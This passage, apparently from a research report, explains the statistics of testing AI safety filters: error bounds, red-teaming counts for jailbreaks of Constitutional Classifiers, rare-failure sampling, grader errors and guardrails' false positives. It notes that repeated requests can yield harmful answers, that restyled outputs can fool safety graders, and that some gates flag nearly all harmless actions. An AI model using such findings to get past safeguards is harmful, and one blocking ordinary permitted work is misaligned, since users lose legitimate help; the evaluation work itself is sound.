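Skilled attackers can provide more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates, supposing that a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would then multiply the odds that a model is safe by nine, which is as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts would give when the harm rate in question is 0.1%. If the campaign would succeed equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would provide no evidence, however strong the attackers' record. Developers must try a campaign on a model known to be unsafe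 to learn how often it succeeds against unsafe models. Kaur says that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish this success rate.

### Comparing two mechanisms

Developers often claim that a new mechanism makes fewer errors than an old one. Supporting this claim usually takes much more testing than setting an upper bound on one mechanism's error rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% requires 3,679 prompts for each of the two systems. A test of this size would detect a real fall of that size 80% of the time (80% power) and would falsely indicate an improvement 5% of the time when none exists. Testing for changes for the worse as well raises the requirement to 4,670 prompts per system.

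The first figure comes from a standard formula:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, 1.645 sets the 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.842 sets the 80% power. With 3,679 prompts, the old system would make about 37 errors on average and the new one about 18. The gap between two such counts varies by about seven by chance, so a gap of 18 or 19 is usually large enough to detect. With 300 prompts, the averages would be about 3 and 1.5, and the new system could easily make more errors than the old one by chance.

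Running 299 trials supports an error bound of 1% only if there are no errors. A mechanism with a true error rate of 0.5% would complete 299 trials without an error 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is below 1%, its developer would need nearly 2,000 trials. Comparing it with an older mechanism takes about twice as many trials for each, because the older mechanism's error rate is also uncertain. Testing both on the same prompts can reduce the number, since neither is then tested on an easier set.

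Most public test sets are too small for such comparisons. Kaur estimates that a test on AdvBench would detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% only 22.6% of the time, and one on HarmBench 18.7% of the time. The largest of the eight sets would detect it 59.3% of the time. Halvings are easier to detect when failures are more common, and half of the sets are large enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. Small tests can also exaggerate an improvement, because only large gaps reach statistical significance in them, and those gaps are often partly luck.

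Attack success rates near 50% are uncertain too. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. A defence that seems to reduce the rate from 55% to 45% on a set of this size may therefore have had no effect. They also find that some of the main results in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues would have been inconclusive on public test sets alone.

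Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that large tests can be too expensive for academics. One widely used attack runs the model 256,000 times per prompt at its default settings. Beyer and colleagues suggest that each new test set should include a small fixed subset for development, and that researchers should use the full set for their main claims. There is less reason to keep tests for wrongly refused requests small, since each prompt requires only one answer.

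### Red-teaming counts for Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's work on Constitutional Classifiers shows that rare events are hard to compare even with a very large number of queries. Cunningham and colleagues ranked four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities that red-teamers found per query. The last column of the table gives an exact two-sided 95% interval for each rate, calculated from the counts using the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of events that are rare but have many chances to occur.

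| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.00 to 3.20 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.11 to 3.20 |
| Two such classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.29 to 2.05 |
| Final system, with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.81 |

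The final system's rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but the intervals overlap almost entirely. A direct test makes the comparison more precise. Red-teamers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and 22.2% of the combined queries went to the final system. If the two were equally vulnerable, each discovery would have had a 22.2% chance of coming from the final system. The chance that it would account for no more than one of the 14 is:

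0.778^14 + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778^13 = 0.030 + 0.119 = 0.149

Luck alone would therefore produce a gap at least this favourable to the final system about 15% of the time, too often to rule luck out. The result also depends heavily on one discovery. If the red-teamers had missed the final system's only vulnerability, the figure would have been about 4% (0.778^13), and most researchers would have called the improvement statistically significant.

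The paper's most prominent finding, that no red-teamer in the programme produced a universal jailbreak for the final system, has the same weakness. Four of the 13 attacks on the first system were universal. With four universal jailbreaks found in total, there is a 37% chance that none would be for the final system by luck alone.

The evidence is stronger for the design that the three newer systems share, in which a classifier reads the answer together with the question. These systems had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a split this favourable would arise by luck about 4.5% of the time. But this grouping combines three different systems and uses counts that were already known, so the result is more a reason for further testing than a confirmed finding.

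These calculations assume that the discoveries are independent, which they probably aren't. Under Kaur's rule, a campaign in which each query builds on the last counts as only one trial. Someone who finds one successful attack can turn it into several by changing the details. If a few talented people found most of the 13 vulnerabilities, the first system's rate reflects who took part as well as how secure the system was. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of queries for each system but not the number of separate campaigns, so readers cannot correct for this. Correct intervals would probably be wider than those in the table.

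The conditions also changed between rounds. Before testing the third system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave red-teamers sample questions with the rubrics used to grade answers. They found that the samples and rubrics made red-teaming more efficient, which may have made the later systems look weaker than they were. They also replaced participants' limited credits with free access. This may have led participants to send more queries for each vulnerability they found, which would make the later systems look stronger.

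The maximum reward also rose to $35,000, with more money for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on fewer. A red-teamer might then have decided that it was no longer worth submitting an attack that worked on six questions, which was enough to count as a high-risk vulnerability. The classifiers protected different models too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the first round to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the last. When comparing the first two systems, the researchers argue that the difference in models matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

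Cunningham and colleagues also report that the fastest discovery in the final system took 30 hours, longer than the fastest in any other. This may not be a sign of progress, because the final system had only one discovery, and the fastest of 13 will tend to be quicker than a single one even if the systems are equally hard to attack. They recognise that such measures depend on the amount of testing, so they use the rate per query as their main measure.

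### Finding rare failures with fewer trials

Testing 300,000 random cases to support a claimed error rate of 0.001% ("five nines", or 99.999% reliability) is wasteful if nearly all of them are easy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried to reduce the number of cases by concentrating on those where a model is likely to fail.

The method relies on importance sampling. Suppose a maths problem contains a fraction with 20 possible values, and a model fails mainly when the fraction is 2/7. Random testing would use 2/7 in 5% of trials. If the tester uses it in 50% of trials instead, those failures appear ten times as often, so the tester counts each as one tenth of a failure to compensate. The estimated failure rate is still correct on average, but more precise because it draws on many more failures.

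The tester does not know in advance which values cause errors, so Kim and colleagues searched for them with the cross-entropy method, a procedure from the 1990s. It starts with random cases, then makes the values in the cases the model got wrong more likely in the next round. They ran ten rounds. For the final estimate, they still drew between 10% and 50% of cases from the original distribution, so that the test also covered cases outside the values known to cause errors.

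The test of the method used nine school maths problems, with about 100,000 versions of each made by changing the names and numbers. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b on its low reasoning setting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered every question several times, and a trial counted as a failure if the majority answer was wrong.

Failures were often concentrated, as the researchers had hoped. In one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The method's most publicised result, a 156-fold reduction in the number of trials, came from one problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On the other problems, the reduction was at most about 17-fold and often only two- to fivefold. There was almost no reduction on one problem where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and its failures were more evenly spread.

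The estimates showed differences that an ordinary test would miss. On one problem, all three models were more than 99.9% accurate, but Qwen failed 0.061% of the time, 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b (0.025%).

The savings are probably somewhat overstated. Kim and colleagues calculated each one using the best of many sample sizes, and a tester would not know in advance which size was best. They also simulated repeated tests by resampling stored answers, because generating new ones every time would have cost too much.

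A more basic limit is that the method needs failures to update its distribution, so if a round finds none, the next round uses the same one. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem with too few failures to estimate. When a model made no errors in a million trials, they reported an ordinary exact bound on the error rate of 0.00053%, at 99% confidence. The method is therefore most useful when failures are rare but the tester can still find a few, and it helps less with a mechanism that has never been seen to fail.

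It would also be harder to apply to a safety filter. The maths problems had clear answers and a fixed list of possible values, but nobody can list every way of asking for help with a weapon. Kim and colleagues name safety guardrails as an area for future work. Even a precise estimate for a fixed list of requests would only cover requests picked at random from that list, whereas attackers search for the ones that work.

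*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to a different source of rare failures, the variation in a model's answers to the same request. One answer in 10,000 might be harmful. The researchers create an unsafe version of the model by altering its activations, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to produce it. They report that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answer about 95% of the time.

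This would help a developer find out whether repeating a request will eventually produce a harmful answer, but not which other requests are dangerous. It also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders lack for most commercial models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) continue research on the problem.

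### What a prior contributes

A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that gives a bound at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of tests. It does not mean that this particular filter has a 95% chance of having an error rate below 2.5%. Calculating that chance requires a prior, which describes how likely each error rate seemed before the test, and Bayes' theorem to combine the prior with the results.

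For error rates, statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior because the calculation is simple. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior is roughly like having already seen *a* errors in *a* + *b* trials. After *r* errors in *n* new trials, it becomes Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*). If every error rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally likely beforehand, the prior is Beta(1, 1), and the 95% bound after no errors is about 3/(*n* + 1). For the invented filter's miss rate, that gives 2.5%, practically the same result as the rule of three gives.

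This agreement can make the answer seem more objective than it is. Winkler and colleagues show that other priors meant to express ignorance give quite different bounds when a test has no errors. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice, reduces the bound on the invented filter's miss rate from 2.5% to about 1.6%. Under both priors, there is also a 50% chance that the error rate is above 50%, which few people would believe of a serious product.

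They recommend using what is already known. For the new contrast agent, they chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the known risk of the old agent, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% bound was 0.11%, far below the 1.8% that the rule of three gives.

*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) shows the value and limits of this approach in a real case. A new blood test for a very rare genetic disorder had screened about 13,000 newborns without a positive result before it flagged Casey, a co-author's daughter. The rule of three allowed a false-positive rate of up to 3 in 13,000. After talking to the test's developers, Smith, Winkler and Fryback chose a Beta(1, 999) prior, equivalent to an initial guess of one false positive per 1,000 babies. The 13,000 clean results reduced this estimate to one in 14,000. The researchers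 calculated that Casey had a 5.3% chance of having the disorder, and follow-up tests showed that she did not.

The false-positive rate was also estimated with other reasonable priors. The same initial guess, held with more confidence, gave a rate of one in 2,300, and a lower, less certain guess gave one in 30,000. Even after thousands of clean trials, the choice of prior alone made a thirteenfold difference.

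Winkler and colleagues argue that people should be candid about what they know instead of using a deliberately pessimistic bound. In Casey's case, the pessimistic false-positive rate would have lowered the estimated probability of a true disorder to 1.8% and could have falsely reassured her parents. This is good advice for someone making a decision with their own information, but it is harder to apply to a self-reported result, because the developer who wants a low error rate would also choose the prior.

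If the developer of the invented filter used the same Beta(1, 999) prior for its miss rate, the 120 successful trials would give a 95% bound of 0.27%, far below 2.5%. But the prior alone gives 0.30% before any testing, so the low bound would come almost entirely from the developer's initial confidence. Readers could see this only if the developer published the prior with the result.

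## Correcting for related trials and grading errors

The invented filter's bound of 2.5% assumes that its 120 harmful requests were independent and that the developer graded every one correctly. Developers often write many prompts from a few templates, and most use a language model to decide whether each trial counts as an error. Related prompts and missed failures both make a perfect score weaker evidence than it looks. Short formulas can correct for both problems, but only if the developer publishes the necessary figures.

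### Prompts from shared templates

Suppose the developer wrote 12 templates, such as "Explain how to make X at home", and filled in each one with ten dangerous substances. A filter that recognises one request from a template will probably recognise the other nine. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ (rho). It is 0 if two prompts from the same template are no more likely to share an outcome than two from different templates, and 1 if prompts from the same template always pass or fail together.

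For templates with *m* prompts each, the loss of information is given by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent trials that would give about as much information. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 120 requests give about as much information as 63 independent ones. With no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate rises from 2.5% to 4.6%.

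| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound after no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 120 | 2.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 63 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 22 | 12.8% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 12 | 22.1% |

Even a weak correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size when the groups are large. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, it is 29% of the nominal sample size.

These bounds are approximate because the design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average, and the chance of a perfect score depends on more than the variance. A beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It gives each template its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean is the filter's overall miss rate and whose spread depends on ρ. The upper bound is the highest overall miss rate at which the filter would have a 5% chance of a perfect score.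 For the invented filter with ρ = 0.1, this bound is about 3.5%, between the uncorrected 2.5% and the 4.6% from the design effect. Kaur recommends publishing the ordinary exact bound alongside one from such a model.

Finding ρ is harder, because a test with no errors can't show whether errors cluster. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors for related questions, but these also fail after a perfect score. The formula adds up how far the scores in each cluster depart from the overall average. When every score is perfect, those departures are all zero, so the invented filter would get a margin of error of zero. The developer could instead estimate ρ from an earlier version of the filter that made some mistakes, or assume a pessimistic value.

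An estimate of ρ from a small pilot may be poor. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilots were usually too small to estimate ρ precisely enough for planning the main trial. According to the same paper, the usual corrections also understate uncertainty when there are few clusters, and language-model tests often draw on only two to ten sources.

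*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares ways of calculating intervals for clustered questions. In simulations, only a Bayesian method based on a beta-binomial model produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size. However, the researchers generated the data from the same model that the method assumes, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real prompts.

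### Repeated responses to one prompt

Responses to the same prompt are related too. Language models generate text partly at random, so a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and a number called the seed determines the random choices. Developers can see some of this variation only if they sample several responses per prompt, as Anthropic did for Claude 2.

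Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a single response can mislead. Four small open models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each responded 20 times to each of 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. The 20 runs used five seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses across the models. A grader model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests got responses with different labels.

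For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common label among all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. Taking the majority of three responses raised agreement to 95.1%, and taking the majority of ten raised it to 97.8%. At temperature 0, where a model nearly always picks the most likely next word, a single response agreed with the majority of the five responses at that temperature 98.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% at temperature 1.0. All of these figures are slightly too high because Larsen drew the smaller samples from the same responses that determined the majority.

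Much of the error in single-response tests cancels out in a model's overall refusal rate, because some responses are safer than the model's usual answer to that prompt and others are less safe. The 92.5% therefore does not mean that these tests misstate the overall rate by 7.5 percentage points. Single-response tests are unreliable mainly for identifying which prompts are dangerous. Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. On average, 24.9% of requests received more than one label, but this fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial answers as refusals.

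The instability was worst for requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where it may have been unclear whether to refuse. Of 112 such requests, 89% received their most common label fewer than 16 times out of 20. But the variation matters for any request that an attacker can repeat. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and prompt in which the model complied at least once. In half of these, an attacker would need about two attempts, on average, to get a full answer.

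*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) used fewer prompts and repeated them more. It took 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark, with five from each of 18 risk categories. Four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, answered each prompt three times at temperature 0. In a second test, they answered each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8.

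OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemma 3N E4B had similar safety scores in the first test, 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. But in the longer test at temperature 0, 7.8% of GPT-OSS-20B's responses and 19.5% of Gemma's counted as failures. Broadwater concludes that tests with few responses per prompt can hide large differences in reliability.

The number of responses can't explain most of this gap. Three responses per prompt give a noisier estimate than 100, but they don't make a model look systematically safer. Broadwater's scoring gives half a point to a response that neither refuses clearly nor provides harmful content. Under that scoring, Gemma would get about 0.88 in the longer test, and chance is very unlikely to explain its 0.978 in the first test. The grading or some other part of the set-up probably differed between the two tests.

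Repeating prompts also helps a developer learn much more about how a model handles those prompts than about how it handles others. Each model produced 9,000 responses at temperature 0, but to only 90 prompts. If ρ between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, those 9,000 responses would be equivalent to about 178 independent trials for predicting how the model handles new prompts. Repeating the same 90 prompts more times could not raise this above 180. When comparing temperatures, Broadwater accounted for this by resampling whole prompts instead of individual responses to calculate the margins of error.

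### Correcting the grader's errors

Two figures describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it reports as failures, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly passes. A grader's reported failure rate combines the real failures it catches with the acceptable responses it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

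Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders.

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of responses as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. In 10,000 responses, about 114 would be harmful, and the grader would flag about 102 of them. It would also wrongly flag about 198 of the 9,886 harmless ones, so nearly two-thirds of the reported failures would be false positives.

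When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends heavily on the specificity. In this example, it would be 2.2% if the specificity were 99% instead of 98%, and zero if it were 97%. Developers estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also graded. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within one percentage point requires about 750 acceptable responses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) therefore provides a confidence interval along with the corrected rate, and a method for dividing human grading between failures and acceptable responses to narrow the interval.

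The correction also needs a reasonably good grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If a grader guesses at random, its sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the denominator is zero and the grades contain no information about the true rate.

If the grader flags no failures, the formula gives zero or a negative number, which is useless as an estimate, but a reader can still correct the upper bound. A grader that misses 20% of failures catches 80% of them, so the reader divides the bound by 0.8. This would raise the invented filter's bound from 2.5% to 3.1%, or from 4.6% to about 5.8% if its requests also came from the 12 templates.

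That adjustment still requires someone to have measured the grader's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for customer-transaction agents that detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. The grader reported a 0% failure rate for one batch of conversations. The researchers argue that such a result can't put an upper limit on the true rate without independent human grading. If the invented developer's grader had 20% sensitivity, its perfect score would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 12%.

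*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, shows how to correct for related trials and grading errors together. The study used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then recalculated their results 10,000 times. Each time, they drew a new random sample of whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related, and varied the grader's sensitivity and specificity within their uncertainty. The spread of the 10,000 corrected results gave the confidence interval. The method assumes that the grader was equally accurate on all 65,704 pairs in the study, but the 164 pairs used to measure its accuracy included no pairs of comments by two human reviewers.

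### How accurate model graders are in safety tests

Model graders often agree closely with people on fixed test sets, but those sets may not resemble the responses that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audits safety graders against 6,442 human-verified samples, covering different attacks, models and kinds of harmful content. On average, the graders did only slightly better than a coin flip. They also substantially overestimated how often attacks succeeded, which could make a good defence look weak. The correction formula could not fix such results, because its denominator is near zero when a grader is this close to guessing.

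Graders can also make a weak defence look strong. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of a model's output could raise a safety grader's false-negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. If a grader's sensitivity fell by that much, from 90% to 66%, the invented filter's corrected bound would rise from 2.7% to 3.7%. When the researchers altered outputs to deceive the graders, some graders classified every harmful output as safe. The effect of style is a particular concern for new training methods, which often change how a model phrases its answers.

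Different graders can produce different failure rates from the same responses. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku label about 35,000 responses, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Most of the responses were clear refusals, which raised the agreement rate. Of the 2,915 responses that Claude labelled as full compliance, Llama labelled 940 as refusals. Larsen had no human labels, so it is unclear which grader was more accurate.

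Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used graders on a much larger scale, with 5.27 million responses from 25 models under ten kinds of attack. The gap between the graders' attack success rates varied by up to 25 percentage points depending on the attack, and by up to 24 depending on the model. One grader defined success more strictly, so some gap was inevitable, but strictness alone should have produced a more consistent gap. Which of two defences ranks higher could therefore depend on the grader.

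A grader is more likely to report a false success when an attack makes many attempts. Beyer and colleagues note that PAIR, an automated attack, can require up to 60 responses per prompt. A grader with 98% specificity and independent errors will wrongly report at least one success in 60 harmless responses about 70% of the time. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking reported successes by hand, especially for attacks that make many attempts.

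They also suggest that anyone proposing a new attack or defence should have people check the grader on a small sample, such as 100 responses. This would expose a badly unsuitable grader, but it can't show that the error rate is near zero. Even if the grader made no mistakes on 100 acceptable responses, it could still wrongly flag up to 3% of such responses, by the rule of three.

Asking the same grader again helps little. *The Instability of Safety* checked prompts for which a model had given exactly the same response five times at temperature 0. The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave mixed labels for nine of 154 such prompts with one model and one of 643 with another. Repeated grading can average out these random changes, but it can't remove a grader's consistent mistakes.

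*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the benefit of having a model rate the same item repeatedly, using a benchmark unrelated to safety. Ten ratings by the same model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings, depending on the model. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, the researchers estimate that going from 10 ratings to 20 would raise the effective number only from 1.81 to 1.89.

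Using several different graders is more informative than using one. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to state, before answering a request, whether they would refuse it. They scored the results with GPT-5 mini and five other graders. The graders' scores for individual responses were only moderately correlated, but the new defence beat its rivals under all six. This is good evidence that the ranking did not depend on one grader's errors. It is weaker evidence for the exact success rates, because several graders can make the same errors.

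A grader's instructions can matter as much as its accuracy. Broadwater tried three definitions of failure on the same responses. Gemma failed about 4 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B when only harmful answers counted. The ratio rose to 11 when answers without a clear refusal also counted. It fell to 2.5 when incoherent answers counted too, because GPT-OSS-20B produced many more of those than Gemma did.

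### A published comparison re-examined

Small samples and grading errors affected the 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues at OpenAI. They reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 were better than existing models at refusing harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues re-examined the results for o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two public test sets, estimating the counts by measuring the points on a published chart.

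| Test set and grader | o1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 250 harmless prompts: answered | 232 (92.8%) | 222 (88.8%) | 0.12 |
| StrongREJECT, 313 jailbreak prompts: resisted, automated grader | 274 (87.5%) | 247 (78.9%) | 0.004 |
| StrongREJECT: resisted, human graders | 92% | 90% | 0.38 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. O1's lead on harmless prompts did not meet that standard, so the public test sets alone could not show that o1 was better in both respects.

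Beyer and colleagues used a test that treats the two models' results as if they came from separate sets of prompts. Both models answered the same prompts, so a paired test could have compared their responses prompt by prompt. If Claude had refused all 18 of the harmless prompts that o1 refused, plus ten others, the *p*-value would be about 0.002. If the two models had refused entirely different prompts, the *p*-value would still be above 0.05. The chart does not show which prompts each model refused, so the result for harmless prompts is less certain than the *p*-value of 0.12 implies.

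The grading problem is more serious. The automated grader gave o1 a highly significant lead of nearly nine percentage points on jailbreaks. With human graders, the lead shrank to two points and was no longer significant, because the automated grader had underestimated Claude's resistance by 11.1 points and o1's by only 4.5.

If the human grades are right, the automated grader must have wrongly flagged at least 12% of Claude's safe responses but might have flagged as few as 5% of o1's. Correcting both models' scores with the same specificity could therefore leave part of the false gap between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* identifies this as a risk of reusing one calibration set for several models, which is valid only if the grader has the same error rates on each. An alternative, PPI++, compares human and automated grades on a sample of each model's responses and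 uses the difference to adjust that model's score.

Beyer and colleagues state that the original paper's overall findings remain sound and well supported, but only because Guan and colleagues also tested the models on larger internal datasets. OpenAI has not released those datasets, so outsiders can't repeat the part of the analysis that those findings depend on.

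## Counting false positives and what they cost

A filter that blocks every request catches every harmful one, so a high detection rate is worth little unless the developer also reports how it chose the harmless test cases and how many of them the filter flagged.

### A gate that missed nothing

NeMo Guardrails, one of the systems in Yang's comparison of permission gates, is close to this extreme. It flagged 96.2% of the harmless actions in Yang's test of 300 scenarios. In the larger test of 630, it flagged all 344 dangerous actions and 98.4% of the 188 harmless ones. Yang publishes only percentages for the larger test, but readers can calculate the counts from the group sizes.

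| Gate | Dangerous actions missed, of 344 | Harmless actions flagged, of 188 |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails, as Yang configured it | 0 (0.0%) | 185 (98.4%) |
| List of 50 forbidden text patterns | 293 (85.2%) | 0 (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, with a short prompt | 6 (1.7%) | 6 (3.2%) |
| Yang's rules | 22 (6.4%) | 4 (2.1%) |
| Yang's rules plus DeepSeek-V3 | 1 (0.3%) | 9 (4.8%) |

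NeMo Guardrails gave the right verdict on 55.1% of the 630 actions. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 54.6%.

Yang built the test set and ran the rival systems. NeMo Guardrails was designed for chatbots, so Yang adapted one of its input checks with a custom prompt that asked DeepSeek-V3 whether each action was safe. Yang attributes the 98.4% result not to tuning but to the toolkit's design, which he says rests on the assumption that an occasional mistaken refusal does little harm. But the same model flagged only 3.2% of the harmless actions when Yang asked it directly with a different prompt. Most of the gap must therefore come from the wording of the prompt or the way the toolkit handled the answers. The 98.4% is a fair result for Yang's configuration but weak evidence of what someone experienced with NeMo Guardrails could achieve.

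The table also leaves out 98 actions of moderate risk, which Yang labelled as deserving a warning, so they count towards neither error rate. Adding DeepSeek-V3 to the rules reduced the misses from 22 to one and added only five false positives, yet overall accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.5%. The combined gate made 60 errors, but only ten appear in the table. Some of the other 50 may be dangerous actions that it sent for review instead of blocking, but at least 26 must be moderate actions that it blocked or sent for review when a warning would have been enough. A user would probably regard many of these 26 or more as false alarms.

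### False flags in real traffic

Even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false flags than true ones, because harmful requests are rare in most traffic. Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 (1 in 100,000) are harmful. A filter that detects 95% of the harmful exchanges will catch 95. The number of false flags depends on the filter's false-positive rate across the other 9,999,900.

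| False-positive rate | False flags | True flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 95 | about 0.1%, or 1 flag in 1,050 |
| 0.05% | about 5,000 | 95 | 1.9%, or 1 flag in 54 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 95 | 49% |

The general formula for precision uses the detection rate *d*, the base rate *b* and the false-positive rate *f*:

precision = *d* × *b* / [*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)]

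When harmful cases are this rare, improving detection hardly affects precision. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while halving the false-positive rate would nearly double precision.

Stefan Axelsson brought this argument to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. Even a detector that caught every attack record would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. He concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be.

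Precision measured on a test set is a poor guide to precision in use, because test sets contain a much higher share of harmful cases than real traffic does. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers that check prompts and answers, on a set in which 57% of prompts were unsafe. PolyGuard-8B, the most accurate of the 18 on prompts, had a precision of 91.9%, a detection rate of 90.4% and a false-positive rate of 9.1%. At these detection and false-positive rates and the chatbot's base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would catch 90 harmful prompts out of 10 million prompts and wrongly flag about 911,000 harmless ones, so about one flag in 10,000 would be correct.

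The developer of the invented filter reported 0 false positives in 200 harmless requests. The 95% upper confidence bound is 1.49%, so the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 149,000 false flags in 10 million exchanges. A filter with a true false positive rate of 0.05% would produce no false positives in 200 harmless requests 90% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would do so 13% of the time. The developer would need about 6,000 harmless trials with no false positives to support a claimed rate below 0.05%.

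### Choosing harmless test cases

A random sample of real conversations shows how often an average user will be wrongly refused. The sample must be large, because few everyday requests resemble anything harmful, but reviewers only need to read the flagged conversations and count how many were harmless. Almost all the unflagged conversations are harmless too, so dividing that count by the size of the whole sample gives a good enough estimate of the false positive rate.

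Ordinary traffic contains too few harmless requests that look harmful to show how a filter handles them, so researchers have built test sets of them. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) has 250, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues, 2024) has about 80,000. It used a language model to rewrite harmful requests into harmless ones that still sound suspicious, then used other models to check the results.

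XSTest and OR-Bench both have limits as measures of a low false-positive rate. A perfect score on XSTest's 250 harmless prompts gives an upper bound of 1.2% on the rate. OR-Bench is large enough to support a much lower figure, but its labels come from models. If 1% of the prompts labeled harmless were actually harmful, a perfect filter would appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%.

Yang's test of 300 scenarios applies the same idea to agents. It pairs reading a project's README file with reading a file of passwords, and deleting one project folder with deleting the whole disk. DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless actions in this set (10 of 133), compared with 3.2% in the larger one. The gap could be due to chance, but harmless actions that resemble harmful ones are likely to cause more mistakes.

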